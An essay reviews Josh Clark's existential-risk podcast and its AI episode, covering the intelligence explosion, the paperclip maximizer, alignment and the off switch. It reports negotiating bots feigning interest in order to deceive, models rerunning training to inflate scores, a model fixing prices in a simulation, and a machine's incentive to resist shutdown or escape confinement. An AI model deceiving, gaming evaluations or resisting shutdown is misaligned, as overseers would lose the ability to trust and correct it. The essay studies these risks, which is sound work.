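# The End of the World with Josh Clark and its episode on artificial intelligence

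## The making of the series and its case that humanity could go extinct

iHeartPodcasts' *The End Of The World with Josh Clark* (2018) is a ten-part documentary podcast about existential risks: dangers that could end the human species, or permanently cut off most of what it might have become. Its subjects range from gamma-ray bursts and laboratory-made germs to particle physics and, in the fifth episode, an artificial intelligence (AI) that outgrows human control. In the first three episodes Clark gives the reasoning that the others depend on. He starts from the absence of aliens and ends with the claim that humanity could last for billions of years, provided it survives the next two hundred.

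### Production and release

Josh Clark is best known as co-host of *Stuff You Should Know*. He launched that show alone in April 2008 to reuse articles from the explanatory website HowStuffWorks, and Chuck Bryant became his permanent partner three months later. It became one of the most popular podcasts in the world. The two hosts, who don't claim to be experts, research a subject separately and then discuss it without a script.

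For *The End of the World* Clark dropped that format. He narrates alone from a script, with clips from his interviews and an original score by Point Lobo. The radio company iHeartMedia made the series with HowStuffWorks, whose podcast business it had agreed to buy that September. In the launch notice that the trade magazine Radio Ink carried, Clark said he had been merely interested when he began the work but now believed that "humanity is in real danger of going extinct by our own hand soon". He hoped listeners would come to agree and do something about it.

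The first trailer came out on 17 October 2018. A second followed a week later, titled "Bill, Elon and Stephen", evidently after Bill Gates, Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking, who had all publicly warned about AI. So iHeart used AI to advertise the whole series, although only one of the ten episodes is about it. Three episodes came out together on Wednesday 7 November, and after a week's gap the rest followed on Wednesdays and Fridays until the epilogue on 5 December. The ten episodes last about seven and three-quarter hours in total.

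| Date (2018) | Episode | Interviewees |
|---|---|---|
| 7 Nov | Fermi Paradox | Toby Ord and Anders Sandberg (Oxford philosophers), Seth Shostak (SETI astronomer) |
| 7 Nov | Great Filter | Robin Hanson (economist), Donald Brownlee (astrobiologist), Phoebe Cohen (palaeontologist), Ord |
| 7 Nov | X Risks | Nick Bostrom and Sebastian Farquhar (Oxford philosophers), David Pearce (transhumanist philosopher), Hanson, Ord |
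| 14 Nov | Natural Risks | Ian O'Neill (astrophysicist), Hanson, Ord |
| 16 Nov | Artificial Intelligence | Bostrom, Farquhar, Pearce |
| 21 Nov | Biotechnology | Beth Willis (former chair of a community committee on containment laboratories), Lynn Klotz (arms-control fellow) |
| 23 Nov | Physics Experiments | Don Lincoln, Ben Shlaer and Daniel Whiteson (physicists), Eric Johnson (law professor) |
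| 28 Nov | Embracing Catastrophe | Bostrom, Farquhar, Johnson, Ord, Sandberg |
| 30 Nov | End | Farquhar, Ord |
| 5 Dec | Simulation Argument (epilogue) | Bostrom, Sandberg, Shostak |

Four of the sixteen interviewees were Oxford philosophers, and at least one of them speaks in every episode except those on biotechnology and physics. Ord speaks in six. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, in 2005, and Sandberg and Ord also worked there. Clark also draws heavily on Bostrom's work, so listeners hear one school of thought, explained largely by its members. Bostrom brought the term "existential risk" into use, drew the grid Clark uses to sort dangers, made the estimates of future lives that Clark repeats, and devised the simulation argument in the epilogue.

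Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy froze the institute's hiring and fundraising in 2020, decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff's contracts, and closed the institute on 16 April 2024. Bostrom left the university.

### From the missing aliens to the Great Filter

The Fermi paradox takes its name from the physicist Enrico Fermi, who is supposed to have asked over lunch in 1950 where everybody was. The galaxy holds more than a hundred billion stars, many of them billions of years older than the Sun. A civilisation that spread from star to star at even a modest speed could cross the galaxy in some tens of millions of years, a short time compared with the galaxy's age. Yet astronomers have found no trace of one. There are many proposed answers, and Sandberg helped devise one of the odder ones, the aestivation hypothesis, which holds that advanced civilisations may lie dormant until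 the universe cools because computation takes less energy in the cold.

Clark's second episode takes up Hanson's answer. A civilisation that spreads through space can arise from dead matter only through a chain of steps, including the first self-copying molecule, complex cells, multicellular animals and tool-making intelligence. If nobody has completed the chain, at least one step must be extremely hard, and Hanson calls that obstacle the Great Filter. Our prospects depend on where it lies. Brownlee's Rare Earth hypothesis holds that microbes may be common but planets fit for complex life are very rare, which would put the filter behind us. If the early steps are easy, though, the filter lies ahead, and civilisations at about our stage usually die out.

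In the third episode, Clark connects this to existential risk. He reasons that if humanity has not yet passed through the filter, it seems to be entering it now, and the new technologies make up the filter.

An empty sky is equally good evidence for a filter in the past and a filter in the future, so it cannot by itself show that danger is near. Five months before the launch, two of Clark's guests, Sandberg and Ord, had weakened the paradox further in a paper with the engineer Eric Drexler. They argued that scientists are so unsure how often life and intelligence arise that anyone who includes the full uncertainty in the calculation should see a substantial chance, before considering the silence, that we are alone in the observable universe. On that view, the silence is not very surprising and needs no special explanation. The case for worry then has to rest on particular technologies, which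 Clark spends most of the series discussing.

### How many lives are at stake

The argument's moral weight comes from the number of people who could live in the future. Clark takes his figures from Bostrom. The smaller one assumes that the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports one billion people at a time, far fewer than today. That makes 10^9 × 10^9 = 10^18 years of human life, or 10^16 (ten million billion) lives of about a century each. Demographers estimate that a little over a hundred billion people have ever been born, so nearly a hundred thousand more could be born for each of them.

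The larger figure, 10^52 lives, requires people who exist as software. Bostrom set out the underlying assumptions in a 2003 paper on what is lost by delaying space settlement. He took 10^13 stars for the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, and supposed that a computer built around each star could perform 10^42 operations a second. He allowed 10^17 operations a second for a human mind. On those numbers, 10^38 minds could run at once, which is 10^38 century-long lives every century. A decade later Bostrom gave a total of at least 10^54 years of simulated life for the whole future. At a hundred years per life, that is Clark's 10^52 lives.

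At the 2003 rate, reaching that total would take 10^14 centuries, roughly 700,000 times the present age of the universe. The total therefore requires either an extraordinarily long time or many more stars than the supercluster contains. The calculation also assumes that a simulated brain has experiences that matter, which philosophers dispute.

The episode credits the novelist Ray Bradbury with the estimate of what a star-powered computer could do, but it appears to come from Robert Bradbury, whose manuscript Bostrom cites for it. Bradbury (1999), in *Matrioshka Brains*, described nested computing shells that would capture a star's entire output. Eddison, Marsden and colleagues (2017), in *Matrioshka Brain*, also name Robert Bradbury as the originator. They calculate that such a structure would have 9 × 10^18 times the power of the fastest supercomputer of the day. If they mean computing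 power, that is about 10^36 operations a second, a millionth of Bostrom's figure. Such estimates are loose, but even a factor of a million would only reduce 10^52 to 10^46.

Bostrom concluded from numbers like these that someone who wants the greatest total of happy lives should care much more about making technology safe than about speeding it up. A delay would prevent only a small fraction of the future lives that extinction would prevent.

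### Why existential risks are different

People usually learn to manage a danger after it has harmed them. Cars crash, and then engineers improve the brakes and legislators require seat belts. Clark, again drawing on Bostrom, argues that this method fails when the first accident leaves nobody to learn from it. *Existential Risks*, Bostrom's 2002 paper, lists further reasons why ordinary risk management fails for such dangers. Our institutions and instincts developed around disasters that people survived. Safety from extinction is also a global public good. A country that pays for it gets only a small share of the benefit, so each has a motive to leave the expense to others. Most of the people who would benefit have not been born yet, so they cannot help pay for it.

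Bostrom uses a grid to separate these risks from lesser ones, classifying harms by scope, meaning how many people they reach, and by severity. In the 2002 version, a stolen car is personal and endurable, a recession in one country is local and endurable, and a genocide is local and terminal. Existential risks are both global and terminal, and later versions extend the scope to every future generation. Clark's own examples range from a baseball mascot to a nuclear war.

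The definition is strict enough that a nuclear war that killed billions would not count as an existential catastrophe if the survivors rebuilt. The philosopher Derek Parfit compared a war that kills 99 per cent of humanity with one that kills everybody, and argued that the second would be many times worse because it would also prevent all future generations from existing. The definition also includes some outcomes in which nobody has to die, such as a tyranny that can never be overthrown.

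Clark uses "technological maturity" to mean the point after the dangerous period when humanity has its dangerous technologies fully under control. Bostrom uses it to mean that a civilisation has come close to the greatest productivity and control over nature that are physically possible, whether or not it uses them safely. Clark's definition includes safety, so anyone who accepts it has already granted that a civilisation that survives the dangerous period will be secure afterwards, and the huge future depends on that security.

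### Thorstad's objection

The philosopher David Thorstad, in *High risk, low reward* (2023), works out what happens without that assumption. If every century carries the same risk r of extinction, the chance of surviving one more century is 1 − r, the chance of surviving two is (1 − r)^2, and so on. These chances add up to (1 − r)/r, which is the expected number of further centuries.

Ord was writing a book, *The Precipice*, when Clark interviewed him. It came out in 2020, and 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, an interview from the week of its release, gives his estimate of a one in six chance that humanity ends this century. With r = 1/6, the formula gives five centuries. If a billion people are alive at a time, that is five billion future lives instead of ten million billion. At that risk, the chance of lasting the full billion years is a decimal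 with about 790,000 zeros after the point before the first nonzero digit.

Thorstad also finds, more strangely, that the value of reducing this century's risk by a given fraction doesn't depend on how high the risk is. If every century carries a risk r, cutting this century's risk by a fraction f, without changing the risk in later centuries, raises the chance of survival by f × r. Survival gains an average of 1/r centuries, counting the present one, so the r's cancel and the benefit is f centuries. Halving a 20 per cent risk is therefore worth no more than halving a 2 per cent risk. Eliminating this century's risk entirely is worth one century of human life, which is a great deal but far less than 10^16 lives.

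More generous assumptions raise the value of reducing risk less than one might expect. If the value of each century rises linearly, a 10 per cent cut in a 20 per cent risk is worth half of the present century's value. Cutting the same 20 per cent risk by 10 per cent in every century, for ever, is worth five-ninths of the present century's value.

The model gives large numbers again if risk is high now but will drop to a very low level once humanity gets through the present danger. Thorstad calls this the time of perils hypothesis, after a phrase of Carl Sagan's. Clark assumes it when he says that we must survive the next two hundred years to enjoy billions more. If the risk of extinction is one in six in each of the next two centuries and one in ten million per century after that, humanity has a 25/36 chance of reaching the safe period. Its expected future then rises from five centuries to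 about seven million centuries, nearly all of them in the safe period. Thorstad judges the hypothesis poorly supported. Without it, he concludes, the higher people think the risk of extinction is, the less reason they have to call preventing it astronomically valuable.

Chappell (2025), in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*, replies that the hypothesis need not be probable. Even if it has only a 1 per cent chance of being true, the expected future is still about 70,000 centuries, because 1 per cent of seven million centuries is far more than the more pessimistic model can add. To lower the stakes, Thorstad would have to show that a lasting fall in risk is extremely unlikely, not just that the evidence for it is inconclusive. Thorstad responds on his blog, in *Epistemics (Part 10)*, that this "nontrivial probability gambit" does not directly contest his complaints about implausibility and missing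 evidence.

In a comment on Chappell's essay, Toby Crisford objected that believing in a vast future means believing that the risk in some distant century is almost nil, which looks overconfident too. Crisford then withdrew the objection because the expected future is infinite even if the risk in the Nth century from now shrinks only in proportion to 1/N. That is correct, but the sum grows very slowly. If the risk starts at one in six and falls in this way (one in seven next century, then one in eight), the expected number of centuries over the billion years of a habitable Earth is only about 72, so Clark's figure requires the risk to fall much faster.

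Chappell seems right that the probability of such a fall can't be treated as practically zero, so the expected stakes stay high for anyone willing to let small chances of enormous outcomes guide a decision. Many people are not willing, and the podcast presents billions of years as the reward for surviving two centuries without mentioning that listeners can reject this way of deciding. Clark's call to action doesn't need stakes nearly that large. A one in six chance of catastrophe this century would threaten more than eight billion people who are already alive, and Thorstad himself accepts that reducing it may well be worth the effort.

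## The AI episode on how a machine could outgrow human control

Clark opens the fifth episode with the death of Robert Williams, a worker at Ford's casting plant in Flat Rock, Michigan. On 25 January 1979, Williams climbed into a storage rack to fetch parts, and the arm of a robotic retrieval system struck and killed him. According to most accounts, he was the first person killed by a robot. The machine couldn't detect a man in its path, so it kept moving parts. Clark's later argument also depends on the idea that a machine could end humanity without malice. A sensor or a locked gate would have saved Williams, but the rest of the episode is about machines intelligent enough to get around such precautions.

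### From written rules to neural networks

For its first few decades, AI research consisted largely of writing rules. Clark gives the example of a machine that sorts red balls from green ones. A programmer specifies how to measure colour and which bin each colour belongs in, and the machine sorts correctly until it gets a blue ball, which no rule covers. This approach worked for chess and some narrow expert tasks, but it failed at things people do without thinking, such as recognising a face, because nobody could write down how they do them. Researchers had promised much more, so funders lost patience and the field entered what its members call an AI winter. Historians usually count two, one in the mid-1970s and another starting in the late 1980s.

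A neural network, made up of layers of simple units, learns from examples instead. Each unit multiplies the signals from the previous layer by numbers called weights, adds them up and passes on a result. To train a network to recognise cats, engineers show it labelled photographs, compare its answers with the labels, and use an algorithm to adjust every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. In Clark's account, the early layers detect edges, later layers combine edges into shapes such as ears, and the last layer outputs the label "cat". These roles emerge during training without anyone assigning them.

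Clark puts the turning point at 2006. The notes published with the episode, *Artificial Intelligence* (2018), refer to the "advent" of neural nets around that year, although in the episode Clark correctly dates them to the 1940s. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described an artificial neuron in 1943, and by the 1990s banks were using neural networks to read cheques. In 2006 Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues published a way to train networks with many layers, one layer at a time, which revived interest in neural networks. A leap in performance persuaded the rest of the field in 2012, when a network trained on graphics chips won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. So 2006 is a fair date for the revival of the research, but the "wild dream" described in the notes became feasible later.

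### The black box

Nobody writes the rules that a trained network follows, so nobody can look them up. Clark calls this the black box problem. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* (2023) explains more exactly that researchers know all the arithmetic a network performs, but not why it produces the behaviour they see. Clark gives two examples, and both need correcting.

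Deep Patient is a system that predicts disease from hospital records. In *Deep Patient*, Miotto, Li and colleagues (2016) took the records of about 700,000 patients of the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York, blanked out random parts of them and trained a three-layer network to fill in the gaps. To do that, the network had to learn patterns among diagnoses, drugs, tests and doctors' notes. It reduced each patient's record to 500 numbers. A more conventional program then used those numbers to predict which diseases the patient would develop within a year.

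Clark gives the number of diseases as 93, but Miotto and colleagues tested 78. The 93 may be a slip for Deep Patient's accuracy, which was 92.9 per cent. That accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, since most patients don't develop most diseases, and a program that predicted good health for everybody would also be right most of the time. A better test is how often the system gives a higher score to a patient who will develop a disease than to one who won't. Guessing would achieve 50 per cent. Deep Patient averaged 77 per cent and reached 85 per cent for schizophrenia, but it stayed below 60 per cent for high blood pressure. It beat other ways of processing the same records. Miotto and colleagues never compared it with doctors, so their results can't show that it predicts disease better than a physician does. Their paper does support Clark's point that the system is opaque. They concede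 that the features the network learned are hard to interpret, and propose adding a tool to help clinicians see what drove each prediction.

The other example is a pair of Facebook negotiating bots that became famous in 2017, when newspapers printed a garbled exchange between "Bob" and "Alice" as evidence that the bots had invented a private language. The exchange does not appear in the research paper. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) collected 5,808 negotiations in which people divided up books, hats and balls. They trained a network to imitate those people, then had it practise against another copy to win more points. When they trained both copies at once, the language drifted away from normal English, because the bots earned points for good deals, not good grammar. They fixed this by freezing one copy and mixing in more training on the human conversations. They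 found that the overwhelming majority of the new sentences their model produced were fluent English.

Lewis and colleagues also reported that some of their bots feigned interest in an item worth nothing to them, so that they could later "concede" it in exchange for something valuable. This would have been a better example for Clark to use. Nobody had programmed the bots to deceive, but the tactic earned points, so training reinforced it.

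Researchers have made some progress since 2018 in understanding how AI models work internally. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, a paper from Anthropic, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) concluded that the neuron, a network's single unit, was not a natural unit for human understanding, because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders, additional networks that break up a model's activity into a larger number of features that are easier to interpret. But neurons may have been dismissed too early. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that they could describe a model's workings as concisely with neurons as with sparse autoencoders, and they built a method for tracing which neurons cause a given behaviour.

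The black box is therefore less opaque than Clark suggests, and less opaque than specialists thought in 2023. But researchers who can trace the neurons behind one answer are still far from knowing what a whole model will do in a new situation. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) still describes the training at the heart of modern AI as "less interpretable" than designing software from scratch.

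### Good's intelligence explosion

The danger in the episode comes from a machine that improves itself. The idea goes back to I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing to break German codes. In 1965 Good imagined a machine that surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an intelligence explosion and described the first such machine as "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell us how to control it.

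The argument shows that such a machine could build a better one, but the explosion also depends on how much better the new machine is and how soon it is built. Suppose, for illustration, that each version of a program is 50 per cent better at designing programs than the version before. After ten rounds its ability has grown by a factor of 1.5^10, or about 58. Now suppose that the first gain is still 50 per cent but each later gain is half the one before, so the next two are 25 and 12.5 per cent. The product 1.5 × 1.25 × 1.125 × … never passes about 2.4, so there is no explosion, however many times the program improves itself.

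Time works in a similar way. If the first round takes a year and each new version works faster in proportion to its ability, the ten rounds of 50 per cent improvement take just under three years. If half of that first year goes on experiments that greater ability can't speed up, and every later round needs the same six months of experiments, the ten rounds take about six and a half years.

### Hanson against Yudkowsky

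In 2008, Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky spent several weeks debating whether real AI would follow the explosive pattern on Hanson's blog, *Overcoming Bias*. Hanson is the economist who proposed the Great Filter, and Yudkowsky is a self-taught AI theorist whose ideas appear throughout the episode.

Hanson accepted that AI could bring very fast growth. By his estimates, the human economy took roughly a quarter of a million years to double among foragers, about a thousand years among farmers and about fifteen years since the industrial revolution. Another change of that kind might cut the doubling time to weeks. But he rejected the idea that a single project could start small and overtake the rest of the world before anyone could respond. He thought a capable mind consists of many separate skills and pieces of knowledge, with no master insight behind them. Many teams would develop those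 pieces and would copy, buy and steal from one another, so no team would get far ahead. Hanson also pointed out that self-improvement is not new, and that it did not enable an earlier team to take over the world. In the 1960s, Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, set out to build tools that would help his team build better tools.

Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop was too weak. A mouse makes its user a little more productive but doesn't improve the user's brain, which does nearly all the work. An AI that rewrote its own code would be improving the system that makes the improvements. It could also copy itself and move to faster hardware, which no human researcher can do. Yudkowsky's main evidence was human evolution. Human brains are about three times the size of chimpanzee brains and built on much the same plan, yet only humans have gone to the Moon. He inferred that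 another modest change in design could have a similarly large effect.

Neither picture has held up well. AI advanced through the training of very large networks on huge amounts of data, which needs thousands of expensive chips and favours big companies over the small project with a brilliant insight that Yudkowsky pictured. Several of those companies are nearly level, as Hanson expected. But one fairly simple method has also produced a wide range of abilities, which is hard to reconcile with Hanson's view that each ability has to be built up piece by piece.

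Clark leaves out the case against a sudden takeoff. He interviews three philosophers for the episode (Bostrom, Pearce and Sebastian Farquhar, who later went into AI safety research at Google DeepMind). Hanson could have made that case, and he was already a guest on the series, talking about the Great Filter in other episodes.

### Self-improvement in 2026

Clark tells listeners that machine self-improvement "remains theoretical". That was fair in 2018, but how far it still holds depends on what counts as self-improvement. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the British government's AI Security Institute reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for AI research that needs no human intervention. By that definition it has not happened, since people still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue. But a partial version is well under way. AI systems write code, run experiments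 and, in some projects, test their own ideas. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* observed in January 2026 that each generation now helps to build the next.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports the most direct test of the missing part. Owen and Bye's research group, Epoch AI, asked two leading models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a new training technique. It compared the results with a method that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. Each model had 3,000 hours on specialised chips and no internet access. Sol's technique gave 35 per cent of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15 per cent once the researchers allowed for how much it slowed training. Fable's gave no improvement. Newer models, whose training data probably included the human method, still couldn't match it, so implementing ideas seems to be a bottleneck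 as well as generating them. Owen and Bye conclude that AI is "far from automating AI R&D", though they add that progress has been exceptionally fast.

Other evidence from the same autumn points to a loop that is already speeding up. AI developers track pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. A lower loss means better predictions. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed figures that OpenAI had released for 13 of its models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

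AI did not necessarily cause the jump. gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up this stage of training, then solved the problem and released two years of human research at once. Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss also leaves out the later stage of training, in which models learn to solve problems and follow instructions.

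The evaluator METR spent months inside Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, it found capabilities advancing at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI's own contribution to the research probably explains most of the speed-up. Anthropic told investors in November that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is a doubling of the fastest earlier pace that AI research could plausibly account for. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, believes Anthropic has already met it.

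These findings are compatible with Epoch's, since a tool can double the output of human researchers without being able to replace them. As in the arithmetic above, the open question is whether each gain will be as large as the last. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers the METR study strong evidence that full automation will come sooner than expected, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating with the same number of chips. Some remain sceptical, including the futurist Naam (2026) in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*. Still, the word "theoretical" no longer fits something that a leading developer is making plans to prevent. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight".

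### Paperclips and power

Clark compares Einstein with an earthworm to convey how far above us a superintelligence might be. The worm can't follow Einstein's thoughts and doesn't know there is anything to follow. The comparison makes intelligence look like a single scale, but AI in 2026 doesn't fit that picture, since the models that failed Epoch's test write software faster than any human can. It does make the important point that nobody should expect to outwit a superintelligence.

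Clark then turns to what goals the machine would have, using deliberately mundane examples such as the algorithm that recommends films on Netflix. Greater intelligence would make that program better at recommending films, but would not by itself make it wise or kind. This illustrates what Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis, the idea that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal.

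The paperclip maximizer is an extreme version of this idea. Bostrom published it in 2003, in a short paper on the ethics of advanced AI, eleven years before the book *Superintelligence* made it famous. An AI has the goal of making as many paperclips as possible, so it acquires metal, factories and energy, as well as more computing capacity to help it plan. It also has reason to get rid of people, because they might interfere and because their bodies are made of atoms that could become paperclips. Eventually it converts the Earth, and then more and more of space, into paperclips and the means of making them.

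Those steps would serve other goals too. An AI that wanted to prove a theorem or recommend the perfect film would also do better with more money, more computers and less interference. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro set out this reasoning in 2008, and Bostrom later gave the name instrumental convergence to the idea that very different final goals lead to the same intermediate ones. Giving the AI a modest goal may not prevent this. An AI told to make exactly a million paperclips can never be certain that it counted correctly, so it always has some reason to build another device to check.

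The machine may know perfectly well what its makers wanted and pursue paperclips anyway, because paperclips are its goal. This answers the psychologist Steven Pinker's 2018 objection that the story needs a machine brilliant enough to conquer the world and stupid enough to misunderstand a simple request. In a small example from Epoch's experiment, both models reran nearly identical training runs so that luck would raise their scores, though their written reasoning shows they recognised that the improvement would be false. Fable described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Owen and Bye are unsure how much of this was deliberate cheating and how much was confusion, but ignorance of what the researchers wanted does not seem to explain it.

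A better objection is that the argument assumes a machine that judges every action by a single goal and never has enough. Today's models have no goal written into them. Training leaves them with a jumble of tendencies, and it is unclear whether greater ability would turn these into the relentless pursuit of one thing. The paperclip story shows what such a maximizer would do, but not how likely anyone is to build one.

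David Pearce, the third of Clark's interviewees, warns that even a compassionate AI might not spare us. Pearce has spent decades arguing for the abolition of all suffering, in animals as well as people, and moral philosophy offers at least two ways for that aim to go wrong. An AI that wanted as much happiness as possible might decide that human bodies produce it inefficiently and rearrange their matter into something that feels more pleasure per kilogram. An AI that wanted only to end suffering might kill everyone, since the dead don't suffer. The philosopher R. N. Smart raised the same problem in 1958 against the view that morality is solely about reducing pain. He argued that, on this view, a ruler with a weapon that could kill everyone instantly and painlessly would have a duty to use it.

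Pearce is an unusual source for the episode's main scenario because he has long argued that digital computers can't be conscious and that true superintelligence is more likely to come from biologically enhanced humans. The warning doesn't depend on those views, because a machine could act on a principle of compassion without feeling anything, and the exact wording of that principle would determine the outcome for humanity.

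## The AI episode on control, friendliness and the off switch

Clark next considers whether people could keep a superintelligence under control, drawing mainly on Bostrom. Bostrom doubts that people could confine the machine for long, allowing it to affect the world only in ways its keepers permit. A mind far more capable than its keepers would probably find a weakness they had missed, and the keepers themselves are a weakness. At best, confinement gives people time to build a machine that doesn't want to harm anyone.

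Clark calls this quality "friendliness". The word comes from Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, which used it for a benevolent AI. Most researchers now speak of alignment instead. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) divides the work into three problems: keeping an AI's goals intact while it rewrites itself, choosing a goal worth having, and finding a way to specify goals that doesn't end up wiping out humanity. Yudkowsky thought the last was the hardest, and complained that people preferred to argue about which goal to choose because that was the easiest part to argue about.

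### Taking orders literally

In Clark's example, an AI ordered to make people happy drugs them and keeps them immobile. If happiness is only a state of the brain, the AI has done what it was told. Yudkowsky's essay has similar cases, such as an AI that learns to make humans smile and then fills the solar system with tiny smiley faces. Smiles usually go with happiness, so they seem a reasonable goal, but a powerful enough machine can produce the smiles without the happiness. Adding conditions doesn't fully solve the problem, because people want to be awake, free, healthy and loved as well as happy, and any list they write will leave something out.

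This fear made most sense when researchers expected to write an AI's goal as a formula. Someone who asks a chatbot today for help being happy will probably get questions about sleep and friends. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett (2023) argued that this should make Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) more optimistic. Barnett accepted that they had always expected a superintelligence to understand human values. But they had also said it would be hard to build a function that anyone could use to tell good outcomes from bad ones about as well as a person can. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, came close, because a user could describe an outcome, ask whether it was good and usually get a sensible answer, though Barnett did not claim that GPT-4 cared about the answer.

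Yudkowsky replied in the comments that the difficulty is getting human values into the machine's preferences, and that predicting what people will approve of had never seemed to him the hard part. Human values are complicated, so designers are unlikely to hit them by luck, and a mistake could be fatal. Another commenter pointed out that a short program could also phone a random stranger and ask what is good, and nobody thinks that would solve alignment. Defenders of Barnett's view answered that a language model can be part of the AI itself, with access to everything the AI knows, and can judge every decision as it is made.

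The disagreement is therefore about whether a model's moral judgement controls what it does, and whether it would still do so in a far more capable system. One commenter, Vojta Kovarik, thought that current models do care about people's preferences, but that nobody has shown how to make powerful ones care reliably. There is some evidence that models can act against their own moral judgement. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic notes that its model Claude Fable 5 talked itself into fixing prices in a simulated business, although it had earlier described price-fixing as unethical.

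Barnett seems right that the literal-minded genie is now a poor model of how AI goes wrong. That removes one of Clark's examples, but not the paperclip maximizer, which never depended on a misunderstanding.

### Whose values?

Even an AI that does what people mean needs to know which people to follow, and Clark raises the problem that humanity has no agreed morality to give it. Agreement might not be enough either, since people in most past societies accepted slavery, and a machine built to preserve their values would have preserved slavery too. Yudkowsky makes the same objection to every short list of moral principles. If the people who wrote the list were wrong, it provides no way to correct the mistake, and an AI following it would give no weight to anything they left out.

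Clark describes two ways around this. One is whole brain emulation, which would copy a human brain, including its moral sense, into software. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom describes how technicians might scan a preserved brain in great detail, use computers to turn the scans into a model of its neurons and their connections, and run the model on a very powerful machine. Nobody would need to understand how the brain thinks or write down what it values.

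This assumes that the scan captures whatever gives a person their values, and that those values survive when the copy runs a thousand times faster or can duplicate itself. It also assumes that somebody chose the right person to scan. Human motives include cruelty and ambition, and few people have ever had the power such a copy might have.

Bostrom also worried that research into copying a whole brain might, long before it succeeded, teach engineers enough to build an AI that used some of the brain's methods but lacked its values. Such an AI could be more dangerous than either a faithful copy or an ordinary AI. Even a successful emulation would only postpone the problem, because the emulated people would probably build an artificial superintelligence and have to make that safe too.

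Brain emulation is still far from copying a person. In October 2024 researchers published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, roughly 600,000 times as many. A simplified computer model based on the fly's wiring correctly predicted some of the neurons involved in feeding, but a wiring diagram leaves out much of what a faithful copy would need, including how connections change as the animal learns. Language models became capable without brain emulation, so if AI ever reaches superintelligence, it will very likely do so before emulation could supply its morals.

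### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky proposed the second way around the problem, which is called "coherent extrapolated vision" in the episode. The correct last word is "volition", meaning will. Yudkowsky introduces the idea with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he believes the diamond is in it, but it is in box B. Someone who knows this and gives Fred box A has followed his decision but not his volition.

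Yudkowsky extends this from one mistaken belief to all of a person's ignorance and confusion, and from Fred to everybody. The AI should work out what we would wish for "if we knew more, thought faster", were closer to the people we would like to be, and had grown up further together. It should act where these improved wishes agree. A strong and clear preference held by 10 per cent of people might outweigh a weak and confused one held by 60 per cent, so this is not a majority vote. The AI should need less agreement to prevent something than to impose it. If people's wishes proved too chaotic to predict, it should call a programmer or shut itself down instead of guessing.

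The proposal assumes that the question of what people would want after so much change has a definite answer, and that a machine could find it from knowledge of their minds. It also assumes that billions of people would agree on enough to guide the machine. LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* lists two main problems with the proposal: human values may not converge, and the system would be very difficult to build. Bostrom adds in *Superintelligence* that somebody must decide in advance whose wishes count, which raises awkward questions about children, animals and the dead. But he also sees a political advantage. A believer and an atheist might each expect better-informed people to agree with them, so both could accept the procedure without fighting over who controls the machine.

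The same wiki page says that Yudkowsky considered the idea obsolete almost as soon as he published it. The essay does contain the words "already obsolete", but Yudkowsky's complaint there is narrower. He had realised that he was confusing a starting procedure for asking humanity what it wants with a description of a pleasant world to live in. He kept the starting procedure, which humanity's extrapolated wishes could then replace with something else or no AI at all.

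Yudkowsky later raised a deeper objection. His 2022 essay *AGI Ruin* called coherent extrapolated volition unworkable for a first attempt at highly capable AI, because it requires designers to get far too much right. In his 2023 reply to Barnett, he favoured more modest aims such as corrigibility, a willingness to let people correct the machine or switch it off. He now doubts that developers can achieve even that with present methods, and campaigns for them to stop. Clark presents coherent extrapolated volition, then fourteen years old, as a possible solution, but Yudkowsky, who invented it, no longer expects it to save humanity.

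### Why not switch it off?

Clark gives several reasons why people might fail to use the off switch. The first follows from the paperclip argument. A machine can't pursue its goal while it is off, so it has a reason to resist being switched off.

Researchers had begun work on this before Clark recorded the series. MIRI's publications list includes "Safely Interruptible Agents", a 2016 paper by Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute. The paper describes a robot that earns rewards for moving boxes, both indoors and outdoors. Its owner carries it inside whenever it rains. Because these interruptions reduce its rewards, the robot may learn to avoid outdoor work. Orseau and Armstrong showed that some standard learning methods can keep the interruptions from affecting what the robot learns, and that others need only a small change to do so.

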